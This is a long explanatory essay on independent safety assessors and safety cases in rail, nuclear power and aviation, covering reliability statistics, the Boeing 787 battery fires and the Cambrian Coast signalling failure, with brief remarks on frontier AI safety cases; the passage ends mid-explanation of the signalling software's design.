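# Independent safety assessors in rail, nuclear power and aviation, and what frontier AI can learn from them

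## What an independent safety assessor judges

An independent safety assessor decides whether other people's reasons for calling a system safe are good enough. Railways, nuclear power and aviation all rely on such reviewers because somebody has to approve each new system before experience can show whether it prevents accidents. A railway cannot run a new signalling system for twenty years to find out whether it will ever send two trains into the same stretch of track, and a regulator cannot wait to see whether a reactor's core melts before licensing it.

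The assessor has to judge a body of reasoning, of which test results are only a part. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that aerospace engineers call an aircraft safe because of decisions they took throughout its design to make physical harm less likely, not because test aircraft did not crash. Tests, such as trials of what a bird strike does to a propeller, are one step among many.

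### The safety case and its parts

Engineers usually set that reasoning out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting matters because signalling that is safe on a metro with identical trains may not be safe on a main line that also carries freight. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues.

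*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety case must show that the risk is acceptable, not merely that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests. Good test reports or a completed checklist are therefore not a safety case on their own. The reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

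The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that someone can show to be true or false. Evidence consists of facts that should give confidence in the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating experience. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

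A simplified example shows the parts at work. An interlocking is the part of a signalling system that decides whether a signal may turn green. Its designers divide the line into sections, and their top claim is that the interlocking never gives two trains the same section. Beneath it they might put three smaller claims:

- The detectors report a section as occupied whenever a train is in it.
- The logic never clears a signal into a section that is occupied or already promised to another train.
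- When a component breaks, the signals turn red.

The argument is that a second train can enter an occupied section of track only on a green signal, and that a signal can be wrongly green only because of wrong information from the detectors, wrong logic or broken hardware. The supporting evidence is trials of the detectors, a check of the logic for every signal combination, and a failure analysis of the circuits.

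An assessor looks for weaknesses in this argument. For example, rust or crushed leaves on the rail can stop some detectors from registering a train. This is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in an argument. The argument also depends on drivers stopping at red signals; a train that passes one can reach an occupied section even if the interlocking has worked perfectly. And the test records may come from last year's software when the railway is about to install this year's, but evidence applies only to its baseline, the exact version of the system that produced it.

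The assessor records each objection or question as a finding, which the project team must answer before the assessor closes it. A more ambitious reviewer can write a counter-case, which is a structured argument that the system is unsafe or that nobody has shown it to be safe.

Real safety cases have to cover more than the interlocking example does. *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005) lists the claims typically made at the top level: the safety requirements capture the right meaning of "safe", the system meets them, the organisations that supply and run it will keep it safe over its lifetime, and the assumptions hold. Froome, a safety consultant, also notes that many safety cases never spell out their argument. The assessor then has to reconstruct the reasoning before judging it.

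### Assessment, verification, validation and audit

Several kinds of checking go on around a safety-critical project, and people outside the field (and some inside it) run them together.

| Activity | Question | In the interlocking example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | What does the system do in these trials? | Engineers simulate two trains requesting one section and record the signals |
| Verification | Did the team do each step correctly? | A reviewer compares the software with its specification |
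| Validation | Does the product meet the need? | A team tries the finished interlocking on the layout and traffic of the actual station |
| Audit | Did people follow the procedure? | An auditor checks that the responsible engineer signed off every software change |
| Assessment | Do the argument and evidence show that the system is safe enough? | An assessor judges whether all of the above justifies the top claim |

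*Europe's EN 50129*, a trade article in Railway News on one of the railway standards, repeats the engineers' usual mnemonic that verification checks whether they are building the product right and validation checks whether they are building the right product.

A project can do well on every line of the table except the last. Suppose the specification omits a maintenance trolley too light for the detectors to register. The software matches the specification, so it passes verification. Every signature is in place, so the project passes the audit too. Validation will catch the omission only if somebody thinks to test the system with the trolley. An assessor has to ask whether the requirements themselves were right. The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), guidance from a group of British engineering bodies, includes this question in its definition, under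 which the assessor judges both whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system satisfies them.

The confusion with audit dates back to the British defence standard that created the role in 1991, which Froome helped to write. The draft used the title "independent safety assessor" until a steering committee changed the last word to "auditor" late in the drafting, and people have argued about the scope of the job ever since. Froome thinks safety is a property of the equipment, not of the process that produced it, so checking procedure can never be enough. If the assessor considers failure data essential to the safety argument, a contractor who withholds it because "analysing data is not auditing" has misunderstood the role.

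Assessors read documents, interview staff, watch tests and sometimes run a separate analysis to check a result. They do not do the project's work or repair its safety argument, because they would then be judging their own work. Slides in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Safe integration of the ETCS into the infrastructure* (2017) rule out design, verification and testing by the assessor, and require the assessor to accept a sound solution even if they would have chosen another. Spalding, in *Independent Safety Assessment in the Railway Industry*, advises assessors to report concerns without suggesting solutions.

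### Three arrangements

Rail projects commonly appoint an independent safety assessor (ISA), the person or body that assesses a safety case under the European signalling standards. The ISA gives a professional opinion, and a railway company or public authority decides whether to accept the system. European law has partly moved away from this model. For the European Train Control System, which supervises train movements across national networks, the European Union Agency for Railways' *Guidance on the independent assessment of CCS ICs* (2022) reserves the work for an accredited or officially recognised assessment body. It does so because the standards require an ISA to be competent and independent, but do not require proof of either. The assessment body can be internal if it is separate from the design, risk assessment and operation of the system (European Union Agency for Railways, 2022).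 The guidance explains an earlier edition of the signalling rules.

A nuclear inspector works for the state. In Britain, the licence for a nuclear site requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and specialists at the Office for Nuclear Regulation assess it. The operator writes and owns the safety case throughout, and the regulator does not dictate its format. But the regulator expects a satisfactory case before major stages such as construction, commissioning and operation begin, and it can refuse permission to proceed.

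In American aviation, the reviewer may work for the company under review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it authorises delegates, many of them employees of the manufacturer, to make some certification findings on its behalf. (In aviation, a "finding" of this kind is a decision that a design meets a rule, not an objection.) A scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) lets a whole unit inside a company act for the FAA. Delegates mostly work rule by rule and seldom receive a single document titled "safety case", but they still have to decide whether a colleague's analysis supports what the company says about the aircraft.

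### How safe is safe enough

Assessors in these industries share a vocabulary for how safe a system must be. A tolerable hazard rate is the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures per hour. At an illustrative rate of one in a hundred million per hour, one installation running continuously would fail dangerously about once every 11,400 years on average, and a thousand installations would together produce such a failure about every eleven years. The rate counts all hazards, including those that cause no accident, such as a signal that wrongly shows green when no train is near.

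A system that operates only when needed requires a different measure, its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. If the equipment that shuts down a reactor in an emergency has a one in a thousand chance of failing on demand, and the plant needs it once in ten years, an unprotected emergency should occur about once in 10,000 years.

Designers often add a second protection in case the first fails. Two systems that each fail once in a thousand demands will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that defeats two or more protections at once, such as a flood in the room that houses them or the same programming error in each. If even a tenth of the first system's failures have a cause that also disables the second, the two will fail together about once in 10,000 demands,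 a hundred times as often as if they were independent. British nuclear guidance therefore calls for five levels of defence, from preventing faults to dealing with the consequences of an accident, that are as independent of one another as practicable. Assessors spend much of their effort looking for shared causes that designers left out of the calculation.

Hazard rates suit parts that wear out or break at random better than they suit design mistakes, because a programming error is present from the first day and causes harm whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive. Engineers therefore also give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable the function must be, with 4 the strictest. Railway News' *What is EN 50129?* gives the examples of interlockings at level 4, platform screen doors at level 2 and closed-circuit television at level 1. A higher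 level calls for more rigorous development and a more independent reviewer. The older British railway guidance that Spalding summarises accepted an independent individual at level 1 but specified a separate organisation at level 4.

In Britain, a system that meets its numerical safety target may still need to be made safer. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to record the options considered for reducing risk. An option may be rejected if it is less effective than the one chosen, or if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. So if a cheap second detector would remove most of the remaining danger in the interlocking example, the railway ought to fit it even though the system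 already meets its target hazard rate. No formula defines "grossly disproportionate", and competent assessors can disagree about it.

### What "no failure record" means

Assessors study past accidents involving railways, reactors and airliners, but "no failure record" means that nobody has observed a severe accident in the particular system under review. That system may well have a record of smaller events. The European Union Agency for Railways (2024) counts precursors, events such as broken rails that can lead to an accident, separately from accidents, and calculates the ratio between the two for each country.

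Such records are worth having. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a common belief in safety engineering that organisations can often foresee and avoid catastrophes if they attend to process and learn from near misses. The European Union's signalling rules, published on EUR-Lex, also include a warning that even after successful certification, failures can recur when equipment on the train interacts with equipment beside the track.

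A near miss gives engineers evidence mainly about the protections that failed. It gives much less evidence about whether the remaining protections would hold in a worse event, and none about combinations of faults that have never occurred. A new design may have no near misses, and its predecessor's near misses came from a different baseline.

The same gap makes it hard to tell a good assessor from a lucky one. An assessor who approved a signalling system fifteen years ago, and has heard of no collision since, still does not know whether the safety argument was sound or the dangerous combination of events has yet to occur. It is also hard to tell whether safety cases work as a method. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they do, and note that the nature of the risk makes such evidence difficult to produce, although most practitioners consider them effective. The practitioners'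 view deserves some weight, but they seldom find out when they were wrong.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers now write safety cases because the harms they fear most, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, have no accident record from which to estimate the risk. They have to argue from indirect evidence instead. They also face growing demands to show their reasoning. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework relating its safety practices to new Californian and European rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

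## What operation without accidents can prove

A long run without failures is good evidence that a system is fairly reliable, but very weak evidence that it is extremely reliable.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for N hours without a failure is e^(−λN). A long record without failures is unlikely if the failure rate is high, so an assessor can rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than, say, 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λN) equal to 0.05 gives λN ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. This result is known as the rule of three.

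If a signalling computer has run for 3,000 hours (about four months) without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is one failure per thousand hours. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour. To show with the same confidence that it meets that limit, the computer would have to run without failure for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand identical computers running day and night would need about 340 years.

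The target itself is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that fails once in a billion hours has about a 10% chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

The 3/N figure is an upper bound on the accident rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but we can't tell which from a record without accidents.

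The same reasoning applies to equipment that operates only when needed, except that assessors count demands instead of hours. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a protection system that handles 4,602 test demands without failing. An assessor can then be 99% confident that its probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000.

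### What the calculation takes for granted

The rule holds only if the system stays the same, the past use resembles the future use, and somebody notices every failure.

Software changes often, and a repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to regain high confidence is to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. When a test team finds and fixes a failure, it is more cautious to leave the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example in which the goal is a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. Leaving one failure on the record raises the total number of test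 demands needed from 4,602 to 9,229.

The conditions in which a system is used also change, sometimes while the system itself stays the same. A self-driving car that has driven safely around a city through autumn and winter has not yet driven in the traffic and light of spring and summer. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a way to carry over some of the earlier evidence, provided the assessor has good reason to believe that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one. Somebody has to argue for that from what is known about the roads and the car, because the mathematics cannot establish it.

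Failures can be hard to notice. Suppose a safety monitor can stop a self-driving car from carrying out a manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, it may have prevented a crash or braked for no reason, and an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. Some logs record only that a failure occurred, without distinguishing a missed danger from a false alarm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that analysts who try to use such coarse records cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

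The formula also assumes that each hour or demand is independent of the last. Real failures tend to cluster, because the conditions that trigger them persist. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when an assessor doubts this independence, more failure-free tests can eventually reduce confidence in a reliability bound. This is because an unreliable system whose successes come in long streaks could also produce a long run without failures. The effect disappears if the assessor has grounds to think the system may contain no faults.

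### Two papers from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined the methods engineers had hoped would get round the rule of three. Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one computer on test, and 114 years with 10,000.

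One possible method was to fix bugs as they appear, plot the improvement and extrapolate. In the data that Butler and Finelli used, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than one in a thousand after its sixth. They extended the trend and calculated that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

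The reason is that frequent bugs appear early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same thing in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

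Another candidate was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, a voted system that runs once a second has about a one in 100 million chance of failing per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, that chance could be as high as one in 100.

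John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. A team couldn't show that failures are independent by testing a better set of programs, because shared failures might be rare enough to go unseen for a century and still common enough to invalidate the claim.

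Systems that receive few inputs in service but can process test inputs quickly are an exception. If a system gets one input a day in service but can handle ten a second on the test bench, the average test time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. Flight controls cannot benefit because they take in ten or more inputs a second in service. Equipment that shuts down a reactor is a better candidate, at least for more modest targets.

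Littlewood and Strigini also asked what somebody with no prior opinion should expect after watching a system run without failure for a time t₀. Under their model, the chance of it surviving a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, an observer must first see the system run for a billion hours without failure.

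Prior knowledge can improve those odds, but it then has to supply nearly all of the confidence. In their example, an observer who is willing to test for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more hours without failure must have nearly that much confidence before testing begins.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the evidence. They were correcting people who had quoted the earlier paper as setting a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit had already moved, because faster computers made much longer simulated tests practical. The main doubts then became whether the test equipment represented reality and correctly recognised failures.

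Standards have not resolved the difficulty. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at safety integrity level 4, but another part of the standard says such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Some engineers would rather drop the numbers and insist on good practice. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between practices still means judging which will leave fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. They seem right, though that doesn't mean anyone can answer the question precisely.

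### How doubt swamps a small number

If most of the confidence in a system must come from somewhere other than testing, an assessor needs an honest way to state it. Bishop and colleagues trace their interest in this problem to the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the software protecting the reactor would fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. At one stage, some seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know whether this reasoning ever works.

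Take an assessor who is 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is at most 1 in 10,000, and who will not commit to anything further. In the worst case consistent with that statement, there is a 99% chance that the system fails on exactly 1 demand in 10,000 and a 1% chance that it fails every time. Writing y for the claimed probability and x for the doubt, the chance of failure on the next demand is

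y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy = 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.010099

or about 1 in 100. The doubt contributes a hundred times as much as the claimed failure rate. Improving the claim to one in a billion would barely change the answer. To be sure of 1 in 1,000 by this route, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident of 1 in 10,000, and few people could defend such a figure.

A system with a flawed safety argument does not usually fail every time. But even if it would fail only one time in ten, a 1% chance that the argument is flawed raises the overall chance of failure to about 1 in 900, eleven times the claimed figure.

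Tests can reduce the doubt, quickly at first, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who starts 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0005. In the last column, the assessor also believes there is a 90% chance that the system has no faults.

| Failure-free demands | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand | The same, with a 90% chance of no faults |
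|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00040 |
| 100 | 0.00054 | 0.00008 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00003 |

Without a belief in perfection, the middle column can never fall below 0.0005, however long testing continues, because the assessor has said nothing about how likely smaller values are. A belief that the system may be perfect removes that floor and may also be easier to defend. An engineer can cite a very simple design and a mathematical proof of its logic as reasons to think the team may have got it completely right. It is much harder to explain why a system known to have faults should fail once in ten million demands rather than once in ten thousand.

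The quick improvement in the table occurs only if the tests address what the assessor doubts. For example, simulating a thousand trains does not help determine whether the specification omits a hazard such as the maintenance trolley.

This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor assigns a prior probability to every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can justify, then uses the full set of prior probabilities that gives the worst result while still fitting those beliefs.

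This caution can greatly increase the amount of failure-free operation needed. In Salako and Muhammad's comparison, an analyst who treats every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to reach 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be failure-free. An analyst who specifies only a few points of the same prior needs 46,861. With some priors, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

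No single set of pessimistic beliefs is safe for every purpose, either. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that beliefs which give the worst answer to one question, such as the expected failure rate, may give an optimistic answer to another, such as the chance of operating for a future period without failure. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a cautious figure from one calculation will remain cautious in the next.

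Researchers have also applied the method to systems that enter service gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe work in which the operator of an autonomous vehicle begins with limited use, so that little is at risk, and expands use as failure-free driving raises the cautious prediction for the next stage. This approach suits risks that build up with exposure, but it helps much less with a failure that would be intolerable even once. For ultra-high reliability, according to the 2025 paper, the few beliefs the assessor supplies will still strongly influence the result.

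### The Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. On January 7, 2013, one of these batteries caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. Both incidents involved venting, in which an overheated cell releases its contents.

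Boeing had predicted that venting would happen about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Boston fire.

If the prediction was right, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours was 0.0052. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random, independent events, the chance of two or more was 1 − e^(−0.0052) × 1.0052, or about 1 in 74,000. If the predicted rate applied to each battery separately, the chance was about 1 in 19,000. The two failures may have had a common cause, which would make the second less of a coincidence, but the chance of at least one was still only about 1 in 190. Two events are too few to measure the true rate, but it would have to be nearly 70 times the prediction for two or more events in 52,000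 hours to have even a 5% chance.

The prediction was based on about 14,000 industrial lithium-ion cells of similar design that GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, had in service, none of which had failed. If each cell had run for, say, a year, together they would have accumulated about 123 million hours. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about one failure in 5 million hours for an eight-cell battery, which is not far from Boeing's figure.

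But industrial cells are not flown several times a day. The NTSB accepted that the statistical method was normal industry practice for parts under similar stress, but found no documented analysis showing that the stresses were similar. The calculation may have been correct for industrial cells without being valid for the aircraft's batteries.

Boeing recognised that a short circuit inside a cell could cause venting, but made a second, more damaging assumption that the effects would stay in that cell and not start a fire. Its analysis identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire, so the strictest requirement, one in a billion flight hours, applied to overcharging. In Boston an internal short circuit set off thermal runaway, an uncontrolled rise in temperature and pressure, which spread from one cell to the other seven.

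The main evidence against such spreading was a single test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a battery. The cell smoked and its neighbours did not vent. But this was a pre-production battery without the aircraft's electrical grounding, and it was tested well below the maximum operating temperature of 158°F (70°C). After the fires, US investigators repeated the nail test at that temperature and the runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran three tests and saw it spread in the two that reproduced the aircraft's grounding.

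In another test, in 2009, a battery was accidentally overcharged and one cell vented without affecting the rest. The NTSB rejected this as a second success because the test was never designed to examine whether a short circuit would spread.

Boeing's safety assessment neither identified the no-spread assumption nor justified applying it under all operating conditions. Boeing staff authorised to act for the FAA and the FAA's own engineers missed this in several reviews. Yet Boeing said it was following draft FAA guidance that already called for the assessment to justify its assumptions, and for extra caution wherever it could not.

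### What remains for the assessor

When the operating record can't prove that a system is safe enough, the assessor has to rely on the design, the reasoning about it, the way the team developed it and the assumptions behind all three. None of these can show that the failure rate is as low as one in a billion, but an assessor can examine them all before anyone is hurt.

A good design makes the assessor's work easier. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting the safety functions in separate, simple subsystems and making only small changes to proven designs. An assessor can follow every path through a small shutdown circuit, which nobody can do for an aircraft's software. Separation also allows arguments with two or more legs, in which different kinds of evidence support the same claim, though the assessor has to check that the legs do not share a weakness.

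Mathematical proof can strengthen the reasoning, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and it will not account for the trolley if that description leaves it out.

The development process is weaker evidence that a system is safe than its advocates usually claim. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten earlier systems and every one met its safety target. If we start with no opinion about how often the method works, the probability that the next system will miss its target is 1/(n + 2) after n successes, or 1 in 12 here. Even that estimate requires the company to know that the first ten succeeded. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

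An outside reviewer may add the most by questioning assumptions, because the people who made them have often stopped noticing them. The 787 reviewers could have asked which test result ruled out a spreading fire, how closely the test matched the aircraft, and what would happen if that conclusion was wrong. The aviation guideline on validating assumptions, which the NTSB cites, suggests designing the system to limit the harm a mistaken assumption can do. Boeing did this after the fires. It changed the battery to stop a short circuit from spreading and, in case one spread anyway, put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft.

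## How railway assessors work and what they have missed

Independent safety assessors in railway signalling work mainly to three standards published by CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards. EN 50126 covers the life of a railway system from first concept to disposal, including how a project identifies hazards and sets safety requirements. EN 50128 covers software, and EN 50129 covers the safety case and the steps by which a railway accepts it. Railways outside Europe, including Hong Kong's metro, also write these standards into contracts.

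Two of the three standards have recently changed. EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), replaced EN 50128, which countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw. In May 2026, a new edition of EN 50129, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), replaced the 2018 edition, which the Dutch standards body NEN issued as *Railway applications* (2018). Countries may keep the older edition until 31 May 2029. The new edition mostly updates the material on cybersecurity, support tools and qualification tests. Part 1 of EN 50126 keeps its 2017 text with a 2024 amendment.

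### Who may be the assessor

EN 50716 requires an assessor for all software at safety integrity levels 1 to 4, but not for software below level 1, which it grades as "Basic Integrity". Either the supplier or the customer may appoint the assessor, who may work for one of them. But the assessor must be outside the project team and organisationally independent of everyone in it.

The standard gives two reasons for separating roles. People who do the same job tend to share misconceptions, so someone in a different role is less likely to repeat a colleague's mistake. And anyone who judges safety should be free of pressure from colleagues or managers, and from the prospect of commercial gain.

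The older British guidance said that the assessor should be more independent at higher integrity levels. EN 50716 requires the same independence of the assessor from level 1 to level 4, but its rules for people inside the project, especially the validator, become stricter as the level rises.

| Rule | Basic Integrity | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project needs an independent assessor | No | Yes | Yes |
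| A validator may also design the software | No | No | No |
| A designer may be the tester of the same component | Yes | No | No |
| A validator may report to the project manager | Yes | Yes | No |

The validator also has a power that the assessor lacks. Nobody may release the software for operation until the validator authorises it.

### From the plan to the decision

The assessor begins by writing a plan that sets out the scope, the documents to examine, the order of the work and how it fits the engineering schedule, the pass/fail criteria, and what the final report must contain. The assessor has a right to see all project documents throughout development. EN 50716 recommends bringing the assessor in early, which makes sense because a flaw in the requirements is far cheaper to correct before anyone has written code to satisfy them.

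Much of the assessor's job is to check how the team worked. The assessor asks whether the team chose techniques strict enough for the integrity level and applied them to all of the software. The assessor also evaluates the competence of the project staff, the control of versions and changes, and the evidence from verification and validation. The validation plan needs the assessor's agreement. The assessor may watch tests, inspect the work at any stage and ask for more checking.

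This emphasis on process follows from the limits of testing. CENELEC acknowledges in the introduction to EN 50716 that nobody knows how to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults. The same difficulty has limited the use of machine learning. A draft amendment, EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify the standard's provisions on AI and give examples of uses outside safety functions. It would not change the basic requirements, because standards for verifying AI in railways are still at an early stage.

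The assessor must list every departure from the standard and judge how much each one affects the result. Firms often grade their findings by seriousness. The final report gives a conclusion and recommendations.

Network Rail, which owns Britain's main railway infrastructure, used a System Review Panel of its own specialists to decide whether a system could enter service. The panel received a safety case only after an independent safety assessor had reviewed it, and it took the assessor's findings into account. Closing a serious finding therefore removes a reason for a busy panel to look harder, because it suggests that somebody has already dealt with the problem.

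### Three kinds of safety case

A safety case under EN 50129 has six parts. The first defines the system, and the next two describe how the project managed quality and safety. The fourth, the technical safety report, explains why the design is safe, including what happens when components fail. The fifth lists the other safety cases this one depends on, and the sixth states the conclusion.

The fifth part is there because signalling companies sell the same equipment to many railways, and it would be wasteful to argue the whole case again each time. EN 50129 therefore divides safety cases into three kinds:

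- A generic product safety case covers a reusable item, such as a computer that could run an interlocking on any railway.
- A generic application safety case covers a set of products for one type of use, such as an interlocking that follows a particular country's signalling rules.
- A specific application safety case covers a single installation, such as the interlocking at one station. One half deals with its design and the other with the equipment as the engineers actually built and installed it.

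Each case comes with conditions that the next must address. The product case for the computer might hold only if the room stays below 40°C and a technician tests the backup link twice a year. The case for the station then has to show that the room has cooling and that the test is in the maintenance schedule. If nobody writes a condition down, the later project's team may break it without knowing.

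Under cross-acceptance, a railway in one country can accept a generic product or application based on its approval in another. According to CENELEC, specific applications cannot be cross-accepted, because each station or line has its own layout and traffic.

Similarly, EN 50716 does not require a new assessor to reassess software that another assessor has already reported on. The new assessor must still check that the software suits its new use and surroundings, and that the first assessor credited it with a high enough integrity level. The rule does not mention checking how thorough the first assessment was, which is dangerous unless that assessment fully covered the same version of the software.

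### The assessment body under European law

European law adds a second reviewer. Regulation 402/2013 applies to changes to the railway, whether technical, operational or organisational, and it places the first decision with the "proposer", usually the railway company or manufacturer making the change. The proposer asks whether the change affects safety. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is "significant", considering:

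- how bad the credible worst case would be if the system failed
- how new the technology is, to the industry or just to this company
- how complex the change is
- whether the company could monitor the change in service and intervene
- whether it could go back to the old system
- what the change adds up to when combined with recent smaller ones.

The regulation attaches no scores or thresholds to these criteria. A company that judges its change not significant must record its reasons but doesn't need an assessment body. So the company has a large say in whether it faces an outside review.

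For a significant change, the proposer must define the system, identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has already proved acceptably safe in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The assessment body checks whether the proposer followed this process properly and whether the results support the proposer's conclusions, then writes a safety assessment report. The proposer may disagree with the report but must justify this in writing. The proposer then declares that it has controlled all the hazards it identified.

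The regulation also bars an assessment body from reopening an earlier body's report on the same system if the proposer shows that the conditions of use are the same and that equivalent criteria for acceptable risk applied.

An assessment body needs accreditation or official recognition against ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that carry out inspections.

An ISA judges a signalling system against the EN standards, while an assessment body judges how the proposer managed the risks of the whole change, including any new procedures for staff. But they read many of the same documents and interview many of the same people, and under the regulation, the various reviewers should avoid duplicating work, so it is natural for one firm to do both jobs. Accreditation bodies make this easier by covering ISA work under the same inspection standard. In Norway, for example, Norsk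 akkreditering's *Accreditation scope* lists independent safety assessment as a field of inspection and names EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129 as the standards to assess against. However, a firm that does both jobs can carry the same misconception into both reviews.

### The Cambrian Coast line

The Cambrian lines, which run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast, became the British pilot for the European Rail Traffic Management System in 2011. On these lines, the system replaces trackside signals with a screen in the driver's cab. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. Network Rail bought the system from Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi, and Lloyd's Register Rail was the independent safety assessor. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB),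 reconstructs how the system failed in October 2017.

The coast line then had seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. Signallers entered the restrictions through a subsystem called GEST, which sent them to the radio block centre. The radio block centre kept the track layout and permanent speed limits when it restarted, but it lost the temporary restrictions, so GEST had to send them again each time.

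The programmers had designed the radio block centre to restart itself whenever it detected a conflict it could not safely resolve, and by 2017 it was restarting 10 to 12 times a year.

The specification required safety integrity level 4 for speed information, but GEST was designed only to level 2. Ansaldo's engineers added a human check to compensate. After a restart, the signallers compared the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list and, if they matched, clicked a button to let trains run again. The check could work only if the screen showed the restrictions held in the radio block centre, and if no single fault could both stop the upload and make the screen inaccurate.

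GEST's program consisted of several threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. But one thread, called Operation, both supplied the restrictions to the radio block centre and processed the centre's replies for display to the signallers.

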